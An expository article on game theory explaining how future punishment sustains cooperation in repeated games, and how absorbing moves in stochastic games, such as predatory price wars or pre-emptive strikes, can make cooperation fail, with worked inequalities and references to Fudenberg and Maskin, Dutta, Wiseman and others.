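# Repeated games in which one deviation changes the game for good

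## How future punishment sustains cooperation, and what an absorbing state is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A repeated game models a lasting relationship, such as one between trading partners or neighbouring states, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. The central finding about repeated games is that players who would cheat one another in a single meeting can cooperate over a long series of meetings, without a court to enforce their promises, because whoever cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. This finding assumes that tomorrow's game will be the same as today's, but in many real relationships one party can make a move that changes the game. For example, a business partner may gain sole control of the firm's money, or a state may disarm its neighbour. The others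 may then have no means of retaliating, in which case the usual explanation for cooperation no longer applies.

### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

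Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). The political scientist Robert Axelrod chose the payoffs below for a computer tournament. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

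Now suppose that the two players meet again every period. The prisoner's dilemma becomes the *stage game*, the single round that they repeat. Each player gives less weight to later payoffs, as measured by the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next period counts as δ today, a payoff of 1 in the period after that counts as δ², and so on. A patient player has a δ near 1. John Nash, in comments on a draft by Flood, pointed out that δ can also stand for the chance that another round will take place. If that chance is 0.9, a player can expect ten rounds, including the current one. To compare a long stream of payoffs with a single round, game theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ and call the result the *average payoff*. A payoff of 3 in every period has a discounted sum of 3/(1 − δ), so its average payoff is 3.

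In the same comments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Nash described the strategy that game theorists now call *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Against a player who follows it, steady cooperation has an average payoff of 3. A single defection brings 5 once and then 1 in every later period, for an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperation is at least as good when

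3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which works out at δ ≥ 0.5. Two sufficiently patient players who both follow grim trigger are therefore in Nash equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium as well, so patience makes cooperation possible without making it certain.

Cooperation needs more patience when the temptation to deviate is larger. Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), describes a game in which Rowena can split a sum evenly with Colin, for 10 each, or greedily, for 100 to herself and 1 to him. Colin can cancel the division, and then both get nothing. If he threatens to cancel every division that follows a greedy one, Rowena must choose between 10 a year forever and 100 once. Splitting evenly is worth at least as much to her only if 10 ≥ 100(1 − δ), where δ is the value she puts today on a dollar next year, so she will take the 100 if δ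 is below 0.9.

Colin's threat is also weak because he would lose his own payoff every year he punished Rowena, so if she ignored it, he would do better to give up than to punish her for ever. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game. Once one player is going to defect anyway, the other's best reply is to defect, so both are willing to carry out the punishment.

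### The folk theorem and its hidden premise

Punishment is limited by the *minmax value*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1, since a player who faces a constant defector can always defect too. Grim trigger pushes a deviator down to that level, so when δ is below 0.5 no other punishment can keep both players cooperating in every round. In Aumann's game Colin can hold Rowena to a payoff of 0.

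The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew a version of it long before anyone could say who had proved it first. Economists most often cite the version in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It applies to any payoffs that the players could jointly bring about and that give each of them more than their minmax value. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields exactly those payoffs on average, using threats that the players would want to carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs include 3 each, 1.1 each, and many unequal outcomes in between, so the theorem shows what patient players could sustain but doesn't predict what they will do.

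The core of the proof is a comparison between the gain from deviating and the loss from punishment. A player who deviates gains at most a fixed amount in one period, which has weight 1 − δ in the average payoff. The punishment lowers the player's payoff in all later periods, which together have weight δ. As δ approaches 1, the weighted gain shrinks towards zero but the weighted loss does not, so the gain is, in Fudenberg and Maskin's words, "swamped by the prospect of being minimaxed forever after".

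Getting players to carry out the punishment is harder. With two players, each holds the other to its minmax value for a set number of rounds after a deviation, and then both return to cooperation. If either fails to punish, the count starts again. With three or more players, this mutual punishment may be impossible, and the punishers need a small reward afterwards for punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require that one player's payoff can be raised or lowered separately from the others'. In their example of what goes wrong without this condition, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can hurt a deviator without suffering equally or collect a private reward for doing so. However patient the players are, no credible punishment can push anyone below 1/4, although the minmax value is 0.

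Future punishment sustains cooperation only if the gain from deviating ends after one period and the punishment remains available in every later period. A repeated game meets both conditions by construction, because the players are, as Aumann put it, "playing the same game G, with the same players, year after year". Rowena cannot use her 100 to buy Colin out, and she cannot take away his power to cancel. Aumann's everyday example is a businessman who cheats his customers, makes a short-term profit and does not stay in business long. This is right for a businessman who needs customers next year. If he can cheat them of enough to retire on, he is playing a different game, and the folk theorem does not apply.

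Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat any repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game". They show that cooperation in the earlier stretch depends on whether the end-game still holds a severe enough threat, not on how long the relationship lasts. One of their examples is an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor falls gradually from nearly 1 towards 0.5. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A lone cooperator gets −3, and a lone defector gets either 4 or 5, depending on the version. By the same arithmetic as before, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 when the lone defector gets 4, and this condition always holds. When the lone defector gets 5, cooperation requires at least 0.6, and the discount factor eventually drops below that. The players defect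 from then on, and because everyone can foresee this, cooperation unravels back to the first round. In this version the only equilibrium payoff is 0 each, even though the game never ends and the players can start out as patient as one likes.

Benoît and Krishna obtain their weak end-game by making the players gradually less patient. A player who could disable all later punishment with one act would produce a weak end-game much more directly. The model of a repeated game cannot represent such an act, because the act would change the game itself.

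### Stochastic games and absorbing states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the *stochastic game*, which has a set of possible *states*. The payoffs in each round depend on the current state as well as on the players' actions. In each round, the players see the current state, choose their actions at the same time and collect their payoffs. A chance draw then selects the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the actions just taken. Each action therefore affects both the current payoff and the odds of reaching each state next, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) explain in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. A player may have to give up payoff today to reach a better position tomorrow. The ordinary repeated game is the special case with a single state, so actions cannot change the state.

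According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, every round in Shapley's original version had some chance of ending the game, whatever the players did. That chance has the same effect as discounting. Attia and Oliu-Barton mention that Shapley also noted that the chance of stopping could depend on the state and the players' actions, so the original version already included the idea that a player might end the game.

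An *absorbing state* is a state that the game never leaves once it has entered it. In *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Renault (2019) formally defines a state k as absorbing if, for every combination of actions, the probability that the next state is again k equals 1. The players may still choose actions with real consequences there, but none of those actions can return the game to the earlier state.

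An absorbing state is permanent in a different way from the punishment in grim trigger. After a defection, two grim-trigger players defect for ever because each keeps choosing to. They could still return to cooperation and its payoffs if both wanted to. Players in an absorbing state cannot leave it, even if they all regret reaching it.

Writers on the subject mark an absorbing outcome with a star, so that 1* means a payoff of 1 now and in every later round. The best-known example is the Big Match, which dates from 1957. It is a game of pure conflict, in which the row player's gain is the column player's loss:

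| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

As long as the row player chooses Bottom, the game continues and pays 0 or 1 each round. The first time the row player chooses Top, the payoff is fixed for ever at 1 if the column player chose Left in that round, and at 0 if the column player chose Right. Only the row player can end the game, and doing so is a gamble. The column player can defend itself by tossing a fair coin every round, and the game is worth exactly 1/2 to the row player at every discount factor.

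Patience does matter in another of Renault's examples. If the players choose Top and Left, the row player gets 0 and the game continues. Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, give the row player 1 for ever, and Bottom and Right give it 0 for ever. The value to the row player is 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)), which is 1/2 for a player who cares only about today, about 0.91 at δ = 0.99, and approaches 1 as δ does. A patient row player chooses Top nearly every time and Bottom on rare, unpredictable occasions. If the column player ever chooses Right, the row player is almost certainly choosing Top and so gets 1 for ever. If the column player keeps choosing Left, the row player eventually chooses Bottom and also gets 1 for ever, and a patient player loses little by waiting. In games with absorbing states, patience can therefore help a player beat an opponent as well as support restraint.

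Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, give examples of economic actions with irreversible effects, including investment decisions and the extraction of resources that run out. They also point out that existing folk theorems for stochastic games require extra conditions, which rule out games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs.

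### Three kinds of absorbing move

An *absorbing move* is an action that takes the game into an absorbing state, either for certain or with some probability. It can permanently change the players, the actions open to them or the payoffs that follow.

A deviation may remove the actions that the other players could use to punish it. For example, two partners run a café, and their bank releases money only with both signatures, so each can punish the other's bad behaviour by refusing to sign. One partner then persuades the bank to accept their signature alone. The café has the same customers and takings, and both partners still turn up for work, but the other partner now has no way to punish cheating.

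A move can change the payoffs without changing the actions available to each player. For example, two farmers may draw on the same groundwater until one drills so deep that the water table sinks below the reach of the other's well. Each can still help the other at harvest time or refuse to, but what each stands to gain or lose by it is different in every later season. The change may not benefit the player who made it. A fisherman who nets the last breeding stock in a shared lake loses his own future catch along with everyone else's.

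The third possibility is that a player leaves the game. A supermarket sells below cost until the village grocer closes, and then nobody is left to start a price war if the supermarket later raises its prices. Sometimes the deviator is the one who leaves. A trader who swindles a town on the last day of the fair and then leaves the country is as safe from punishment as if he had disarmed his victims.

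Real cases often mix these, and few are as final as they are in the mathematics. The café partner might win in court, groundwater can recover over decades, and another grocer may open. An absorbing state idealises a change that will outlast anything the players care about, much as an infinite horizon idealises a relationship with no end in sight. The idealisation is useful because it shows that the payoff after the defection is the number at stake in the earlier calculation. In 5(1 − δ) + δ, the second term stands for a payoff of 1 in every period after the defection. The defector gets no more than 1 because the other player is still there, able and willing to defect in return. After an absorbing move, the deviator's later payoff is whatever the new state allows. If that is more than the payoff from cooperation, there may be no punishment left that could deter the move.

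## When a permanent gain outweighs any punishment

The arithmetic of grim trigger needs only a small change to cover a deviation that alters the game for good. Let R be a player's payoff in each period of cooperation, T its payoff in the period when it deviates, and W its payoff in every period after that. The average payoff from deviating is (1 − δ)T + δW, so the player has no reason to deviate as long as

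R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δW.

In an ordinary repeated game the other players' punishment determines W, but after an absorbing move the new state does.

### One player with a permanent move

Suppose that only one player has an absorbing move. Let R = 3 and T = 5, as in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, and let W vary. These values are illustrative. Suppose also that the move always succeeds, that the player can make it in any period, and that the partner cooperates until then. Both players know the payoffs, which stay the same over time.

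| W, the payoff per period afterwards | Average payoff from deviating | Cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 − 5δ | δ of at least 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 − 4δ | δ of at least 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 − 3δ | δ of at least 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 5 − 2.1δ | δ of at least 0.95 |
| 3 | 5 − 2δ | impossible for any δ below 1 |
| 4 | 5 − δ | impossible for any δ below 1 |

Whenever T is above R and W is below it, the threshold is δ = (T − R)/(T − W). W = 1 is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger. As W rises towards 3, the player loses less by deviating and needs more patience to cooperate. If δ is the chance of another round, as Nash suggested, the player must expect the game to last two rounds when W is 1, three when W is 2, and 21 when W is 2.9. At W = 3 a deviator collects 5 once and then does exactly as well as it would have by cooperating, so caring more about the future gives it no reason to cooperate.

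Cooperation breaks down when the new state is permanent and at least as good for the deviator as cooperation was. Permanence alone is not enough: the fisherman who nets the last breeding stock earns nothing afterward (W = 0), so he needs less patience to hold back than a player who faces ordinary punishment.

The proof of the folk theorem relies on the gain from a deviation having weight only 1 − δ. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies firms that can bankrupt one another and points out that a deviation in his model can have lasting effects. If W is above R, most of the gain has weight δ, which grows with patience.

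A very patient player gives little weight to its payoff in the period when it makes the move. It cares mainly about its *lock-in value*, the expected payoff it can assure itself by using its power now to end or permanently change the game. In the table, this is close to W when δ is close to 1. The term follows Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), which describes payoffs that actors can "lock in". One of its examples, from work by Rui de Figueiredo, is a political party that expects to be out of office most years. While in power, the party may protect its policy with procedures that its rivals cannot undo, even though they make the policy work less well.

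### When patience makes the grab more attractive

So far the deviator has gained at once, but many attempts to win a lasting advantage begin with a loss. From 1824 to 1826, Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line fought the Exchange Line for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. Wiseman recounts that at one point the Union Line charged nothing and gave its passengers a free dinner. The Exchange Line, which had far smaller resources, eventually collapsed.

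To represent a grab of this kind, let T = 0 and W = 4, and keep R at 3. Deviating now has an average payoff of 4δ, so cooperation survives only if 3 ≥ 4δ, or δ ≤ 0.75. Only a sufficiently patient player will give up 3 today for an extra 1 in every later period. Lengthening the players' horizon, which is the usual advice for encouraging cooperation, would here lead a cooperative player to make the grab.

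A longer struggle deters more players, but never the most patient ones. If the grab yields nothing for five periods and 4 per period after that, its average payoff is 4δ⁵, and cooperation holds up to a δ of about 0.94. With ten periods of nothing instead of five, the limit is about 0.97.

A grab can also bring a quick gain, then a damaging fight, and then a lasting advantage. Suppose it yields 5 in the first period, nothing in the next five, and 4 in every period after that. Cooperation then survives only if δ lies between about 0.40 and 0.94. Below that range, the player grabs for the immediate 5, and above it, the player is patient enough to accept the fight in return for the 4 per period that follows.

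Wiseman (2017), in the *Supplement to "When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?"*, calculates examples of both limits. The firms in his examples sell identical goods, so customers all buy from the cheapest. The firms can collude by charging the monopoly price and sharing the profit equally, or one of them can undercut the rest and start a price war in which nobody earns anything until at most one firm is left. Each firm is financially strong or weak, and only a weak firm can go bankrupt. A firm is most tempted to start a price war when it is strong and all its rivals are weak.

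In an example with three firms, colluding gives each a third of the monopoly profit. At δ = 0.9, undercutting at the best moment has an average payoff of 33.28% of that profit, just short of a third, so the firms can collude. At δ = 0.95 the payoff is 39.5%, and they cannot. In another example with four firms, each gets a quarter by colluding. The payoff from undercutting is 25.6% at δ = 0.8 and 24.7% at δ = 0.82, so here a little more patience makes collusion possible. Wiseman explains the difference by two opposing effects. A patient firm cares less about the one-time gain from undercutting, but also less about the temporary losses of a price war.

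Players may differ in patience. In a two-firm model, Coloma, in *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion*, finds that one firm tries to drive out the other when the first is patient (has a high discount factor) and the second is impatient. If both are impatient they compete, and if both are patient several outcomes are possible, including a war of attrition. *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* also finds that predation becomes more likely as the discount factor rises. In that model, however, the possibility of bankruptcy lets colluding firms reach a higher joint profit, so a threat of permanent exit does not always work against cooperation.

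Economists who study armed conflict noticed the reversal earlier. In the model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos 1996), players waste more on conflict when they value the future more or when resources can grow faster. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) explain why in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, in terms close to the inequality above. A side that settles peacefully shares what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage over its opponent. If doing better today means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of that advantage compound.

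Laboratory evidence also supports this, though not overwhelmingly. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had pairs of students divide a prize each round. One student proposed a split, which the other could accept or reject. A rejection cost each of them a fifth of one round's prize and started a lottery, whose winner took the whole prize in every later round. The responder had a 0.7 chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 0.3 after that. Rejecting the first offer therefore meant taking an immediate loss for a chance at a permanent gain.

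In theory, responders should reject every first offer when the chance of another round is 0.7, and accept a generous enough one when it is 0.3. Once the students had some experience of the game, they rejected 63% of first offers in the first case and 51% in the second, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Among offers of at least half the prize, the difference was larger (61% against 45%) and statistically significant. The theory also predicts many of the rejections when the chance was 0.3, because the offers were often too low. They averaged 0.63 of the prize, and a responder should hold out for 0.73. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports another experiment in which open conflict was also more likely when the future mattered more.

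### What "whatever the discount factor" means

It is tempting to say that a sufficiently valuable absorbing move defeats cooperation whatever the discount factor. The costly grab shows that this is not always true, since an impatient player leaves it alone even though W is above R. Both T and W matter:

| | W below R | W above R |
|---|---|---|
| **T above R** | Only patient players cooperate | No player cooperates |
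| **T below R** | Every player cooperates | Only impatient players cooperate |

The average payoff from deviating moves in a straight line from T to W as δ goes from 0 to 1. If one end of the line is above R and the other below, the line crosses R once, at the threshold discount factor. If neither end is below R and at least one is above it, every point between them is above R, so no discount factor between 0 and 1 sustains cooperation. This includes the case of W = 3 and T = 5, where W equals R.

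If we know only that W is above R, we can make the weaker claim that cooperation fails whenever the player's patience exceeds some threshold. The folk theorem's conclusion about sufficiently patient players then does not hold, but this leaves open what moderately patient players will do.

Both claims depend on R and W staying fixed as δ changes. If the partner can offer the player more than 3 to prevent the deviation, the calculation must be redone with a higher R. W may also depend on δ when it combines early losses and later gains, as in a price war, and then the line becomes a curve. For example, the grab that pays 5, then nothing for five periods, then 4 has an average payoff above R when δ is near 0 or near 1, but below R in between. Moderately patient players therefore cooperate even though T and the eventual payoff are both above R.

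### A grab that may fail

Few attempts to seize a permanent advantage are certain to work. Let p be the chance of success. If the attempt fails, the game stays as it was, and the others respond with ordinary punishment that holds the player to P in every later period. The player still gets T in the period of the attempt. It refrains if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[pW + (1 − p)P].

For a very patient player the first term disappears, and the player will hold back only if p is at most (R − P)/(W − P). With R = 3, W = 4 and P = 1, that is 2/3. The player gains 1 per period if the deviation succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so deviating is worthwhile only if the odds of success are better than two to one.

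When the player is less patient, the limit also depends on the payoff during the attempt. The table shows the highest chance of success at which the player still refrains, first for an attempt that yields 5 immediately and then for one that yields nothing.

| δ | Limit on p if T = 5 | Limit on p if T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | refrains at any p |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | refrains at any p |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
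| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| approaching 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the attempt brings an immediate gain, patience makes the player more cautious, but the player will still make the attempt whenever the chance of success is above 2/3. If the attempt brings an immediate loss, patience makes the player bolder, and the chance of success the player requires falls towards 2/3.

Players will accept worse odds for a larger prize. If W is 10 instead of 4, a very patient player will gamble on any chance above 2/9, or about 22%. If W is 100, a chance of just over 2% is enough. The other players can offset this only by punishing a failed gamble more harshly, and ordinary punishment can't push a player's payoff below the minmax value. With W at 10, lowering P from 1 to 0 raises the threshold only from 22% to 30%.

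In Wiseman's price wars, the loser goes bankrupt and earns nothing, so P is 0, W is the monopoly profit, and R is an equal share of the most the firms can earn together. If that total is no more than a monopolist would earn, the limit for n very patient firms is 1/n. Two such firms can therefore share the market only as long as neither has a better than even chance of winning a war it starts. Wiseman adds that the relevant chance is the chance of winning a surprise attack, which may be slightly higher than the chance of winning against rivals who are ready.

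### Waiting for a better chance

The limit on p assumes that the player's prospects never change. In practice a rival may be distracted one year and alert the next, so a player that can choose when to attack can cooperate for now and attack later, instead of either attacking today or cooperating for ever.

Take R = 3, T = 5, W = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.95. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability 0.7 in most periods, but one period in ten, at random, offers a probability of 0.9. An attempt at 0.7 has an average payoff of about 3.2. This is more than the 3 from continued cooperation, so a player that expected no better chance would attack at once. An attempt at 0.9 has an average payoff of about 3.77. A player that cooperates until such a period arrives averages about 3.5, including the cooperative payoffs it collects in the meantime. Because this is more than 3.2, the player waits.

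If the chance in ordinary periods were only 0.4, an immediate attempt would be worth about 2.3. The player would not attack in an ordinary period, but it would attack as soon as the chance reached 0.9. On average, the partner would see nine periods of cooperation and then an attack. Past cooperation by such a player is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when a better opportunity comes.

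The general calculation is short. Let L be the average payoff from attacking, measured at the moment of the attack. A player that cooperates for t periods and then attacks gets

R + δᵗ(L − R).

If L exceeds R at some moment the player can expect to reach, planning to attack at that moment is better than never attacking. Permanent restraint therefore requires that the gain from attacking never exceed the gain from cooperating in any position the player might reach, however rare. This must hold even in the position most favourable to attack, so a low chance of success today is not enough to ensure permanent restraint.

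Firms that cannot collude forever may still put off a price war for a long time. In one of Wiseman's two-firm examples, with δ = 0.95, permanent collusion is impossible because a strong firm facing a weak one could get 52.4% of the monopoly profit by starting a price war, against 50% by sharing. But the firms can charge the monopoly price whenever they are equally strong and fight whenever they are not. When both are weak, each expects 45.1% of the monopoly profit from this arrangement and only 40.6% from undercutting at once, so both prefer to earn something while they wait to see whose position improves. If both start weak, one goes bankrupt after 106 periods on average, compared with fewer than nine if they fight from the start.

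This reasoning applies to a player that can gain by waiting. But a player that expects its chance of success to fall has a reason to attack early.

### Two players who can both strike

Giving the partner an absorbing move of its own helps deter deviation only if the partner can still use it after the other player deviates first, and the first absorbing move may remove that ability. When both players have such a move, cooperation lasts only if the inequality holds for both.

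Each player must also receive at least its lock-in value from what they produce together. Suppose two very patient players produce 6 per period. A fight permanently reduces this to 5, all of which goes to the winner, and whoever strikes first wins three times in four. Striking first is then worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 per period, more than an equal share of 3. If only one player can strike, a split of 4 and 2 would satisfy it and leave the other better off than in a war. If both can strike, each needs 3.75, and the total of 7.5 exceeds the 6 available. The total is this high because each player's 3.75 assumes that it strikes first, which only one of them can do.

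If both strike at once and each wins half the time, each can expect 2.5, so both would prefer the equal split to that fight. But they cannot reach it, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because someone will later gain by breaking it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that wars of pre-emption generally have this form. Because fighting is costly, both states prefer some settlements to war, however large the advantage of striking first, but they cannot bind themselves to one.

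Fear can destroy cooperation even when neither player wants to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two armed groups that decide in each period whether to attack, and any attack ends the game. If both groups know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible as long as each group gets at least as much from permanent peace as from attacking a peaceful neighbour, which is the earlier inequality applied to both sides. But attacking is also an equilibrium, because a group that expects an attack does better by attacking at the same time than by being caught unprepared.

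The model then makes the benefits of peace slightly uncertain and gives each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them. When a group's estimate is barely high enough to keep it from attacking, its neighbour's may be low enough to make the neighbour attack. The group has to allow for that possibility, and it knows that its neighbour is reasoning in the same way. This mutual suspicion affects which equilibrium survives even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate. For peace to last between two equally armed groups, its advantage over striking first must now be larger than the advantage of a simultaneous attack over being struck.

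The row of the first table with W = 2 can illustrate the difference. At δ = 0.9, a successful grab has an average payoff of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Peace is worth 3, so a single potential deviator would lose 0.7 by grabbing and holds back. Now suppose both players can grab, and that a player who is struck while cooperating averages 0, while each averages 1 if they strike at the same time. A player who expects an attack then gains 1 by striking too, which is more than the 0.7 lost by striking a player who cooperates. With exact information the two could still keep the peace, but under the slightest uncertainty of this kind they fight.

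When the groups differ, Chassang and Padro i Miquel multiply the two groups' margins in favour of peace and compare the result with the product of their gains from pre-empting. If one group has almost nothing to fear from the other, the product of the gains is close to zero and the extra requirement almost disappears. Peace can therefore be easier to keep when the groups are unequal in strength than when they are equal, provided the weaker group has enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

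## Why the folk theorem for changing games leaves out absorbing states

The inequalities for a permanent grab compare one cooperative payoff with one way of deviating, while the folk theorem covers any stage game. Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, names two features of a repeated game that make such a theorem possible. The other players can always punish a player down to the same level, and the same payoffs are available in every round. In a stochastic game, the punishment level and the available payoffs can both change with the state.

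Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that the theorem still holds if the state makes no lasting difference to very patient players. The result covers many games in which actions have long-lived effects, but it leaves out most games with absorbing states.

### Dutta's conditions

*A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) restates Dutta's assumptions. The *feasibility condition* requires the average payoffs that players can jointly achieve in the long run, meaning in the limit as δ approaches 1, to be the same from every starting state. The *minmax condition* requires the same of each player's long-run minmax value. The *dimension condition*, carried over from Fudenberg and Maskin, requires the set of achievable payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player's payoff can move separately. If all three conditions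 hold, the folk theorem's conclusion does too.

Suppose some fishermen share a lake whose stock recovers when they leave it alone. If they start with a depleted lake, they may have to accept 20 lean seasons before they can fish as they would in a full one. Those seasons carry about 18% of the total weight at δ = 0.99, but only 2% at δ = 0.999. Very patient fishermen can therefore achieve almost the same average payoff from either starting point. *Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019) explains that Dutta showed the feasibility condition holds whenever the players can together move the game from any state to any other.

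The minmax condition is more demanding because the player the others want to punish will not help them. For example, if the punishment works only when the lake is full, a deviator might keep the lake empty.

The proof has to deal with what Dutta calls "a much richer set of deviation possibilities", because a deviator may gain in the current round and also push the game into a state it prefers. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the other players hold a deviator to its minmax value for T rounds. Everyone then moves to a new plan that is worse for the deviator than the original one and rewards the punishers.

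The minmax condition makes the punishment equally severe whatever state the deviation has left the game in. The feasibility condition ensures that the new plan is available in whatever state the punishment ends, and the dimension condition allows that plan to treat the deviator and the punishers differently. The proof also has to fix T before δ. It first makes T large enough for the average payoff during the punishment to come close to the long-run minmax value. It then takes δ so close to 1 that the punishers care more about their later reward than about those T rounds.

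In ordinary repeated games with two players, the folk theorem does not need the dimension condition because the players can punish each other, but Yamamoto points out that this does not work in general for stochastic games. A player's payoff during mutual punishment can depend on the state, so the player may be strongly tempted to break off the punishment and change the state.

### What an absorbing move breaks

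Suppose Row has an extra move in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma that fixes the payoffs forever at 4 for Row and 0 for Column. Before Row makes the move, the players can achieve many long-run average payoffs, including 3 each, 1 each, and 4 for Row with 0 for Column. Afterwards they can achieve only the last of these. The feasibility condition therefore fails, and so does the proof, because once Row has made the move, no plan can give Row less than 4 or reward Column for punishing Row. The dimension condition also fails in the absorbing state, where the set of achievable payoffs is a single point and so has dimension zero.

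The minmax condition holds in this example. A very patient Row can guarantee itself almost 4 from the start by making the move at once, and it gets 4 in the absorbing state. The same move holds Column to almost 0. But if Column has a corresponding move that fixes the payoffs at 0 for Row and 4 for Column, the minmax condition fails too, because Row's minmax value is then 4 in one absorbing state and 0 in the other.

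An absorbing state is compatible with the first two conditions if the game eventually reaches it whatever the players do, because patient players then have the same long-run prospects wherever they start. The conditions may fail if play can end in more than one absorbing state, or if the players can stay out of the absorbing state for as long as they like.

The theorem would fail if its conditions were simply dropped. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) observe in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that any one-shot game can serve as the first round of a stochastic game whose other state is absorbing. If two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then receive fixed payoffs forever, the game never ends, but both defect in the only round where they have a choice, however patient they are.

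### Later folk theorems and rare changes of state

Dutta assumed that players see each other's actions. Two later theorems, both published in 2011, allow players to see only the state and a public signal, such as a market price, that gives imperfect evidence of what the others did. Fudenberg and Yamamoto require the game to be *irreducible*, meaning that no single player can prevent any state from being reached. They mention a model of competing firms that gain know-how by making sales and lose it through forgetting, so a lead need not be permanent. Wiseman's theorem about the breakdown of collusion depends on bankruptcy, which violates irreducibility.

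*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009), the early version of the other theorem, makes the weaker assumption that the equilibrium payoffs of very patient players do not depend on the starting state. It gives a method for computing those payoffs even when the folk theorem's conclusion is false. One of its examples has two states, with a different player acting in each. The acting player can either give both players 1 or take 0 and give the other player 3. Neither player sees what the other chose. If the choice does not affect how long the state lasts, each player always takes the 1. If it does, the changes of state provide evidence about past choices, and very patient players can get close to 3/2 each by giving each other 3.

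Part of the analysis by Hörner and colleagues also applies to games with absorbing states. If the signals are informative enough, patient players can sustain payoffs that are achievable and above the minmax values from every state, provided that the set of such payoffs is full-dimensional. In the prisoner's dilemma with Row's extra move, only the point (4, 0) is achievable from both states, so this condition fails and the result does not apply.

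Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, do allow several absorbing states with different payoffs. One of their motivating cases is a technological race in which the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market for good. They obtain a folk theorem by letting δ approach 1 as the rounds become shorter, whereas in Dutta's theorem the players become more patient and the chance that the state changes in a given round stays the same. A firm may adjust its research budget every day, for example, although breakthroughs take years. The chance of a change in any one round is (1 − δ)γ, where γ measures how fast the state changes relative to how fast the players discount the future. As the rounds shrink, this chance falls towards zero, but the expected number of years until a change stays the same.

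The difference matters a great deal for a permanent grab. Suppose that Row gets 3 from cooperation and that a successful grab gives it 4 for ever. Row keeps trying until it succeeds, and in the meantime Column's punishment holds it to 1. When the rounds are very short, the attempt has an average payoff of

(1 + 4γ)/(1 + γ),

which is at most 3 as long as γ is at most 2. At a discount rate of 5% a year, γ = 2 corresponds to a 10% chance of success each year. Cooperation can therefore survive if the grab would take ten years or more on average. In Dutta's limit, where the chance per round is fixed and patience grows, the same attempt is worth almost 4 and cooperation fails, however small that chance is.

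Rare changes can also weaken punishment. Pęski and Wiseman describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players learn about a defection only if the state changes in that round. Cooperation yields 1 a round, a defector gains an extra G, and mutual defection yields 0. The gain from a single defection has weight 1 − δ. The chance of detection is (1 − δ)γ, so as the rounds get shorter, the expected loss shrinks at the same rate as the gain. Permanent cooperation requires δγ ≥ G, so it is impossible if G is larger than γ, however short the rounds are.

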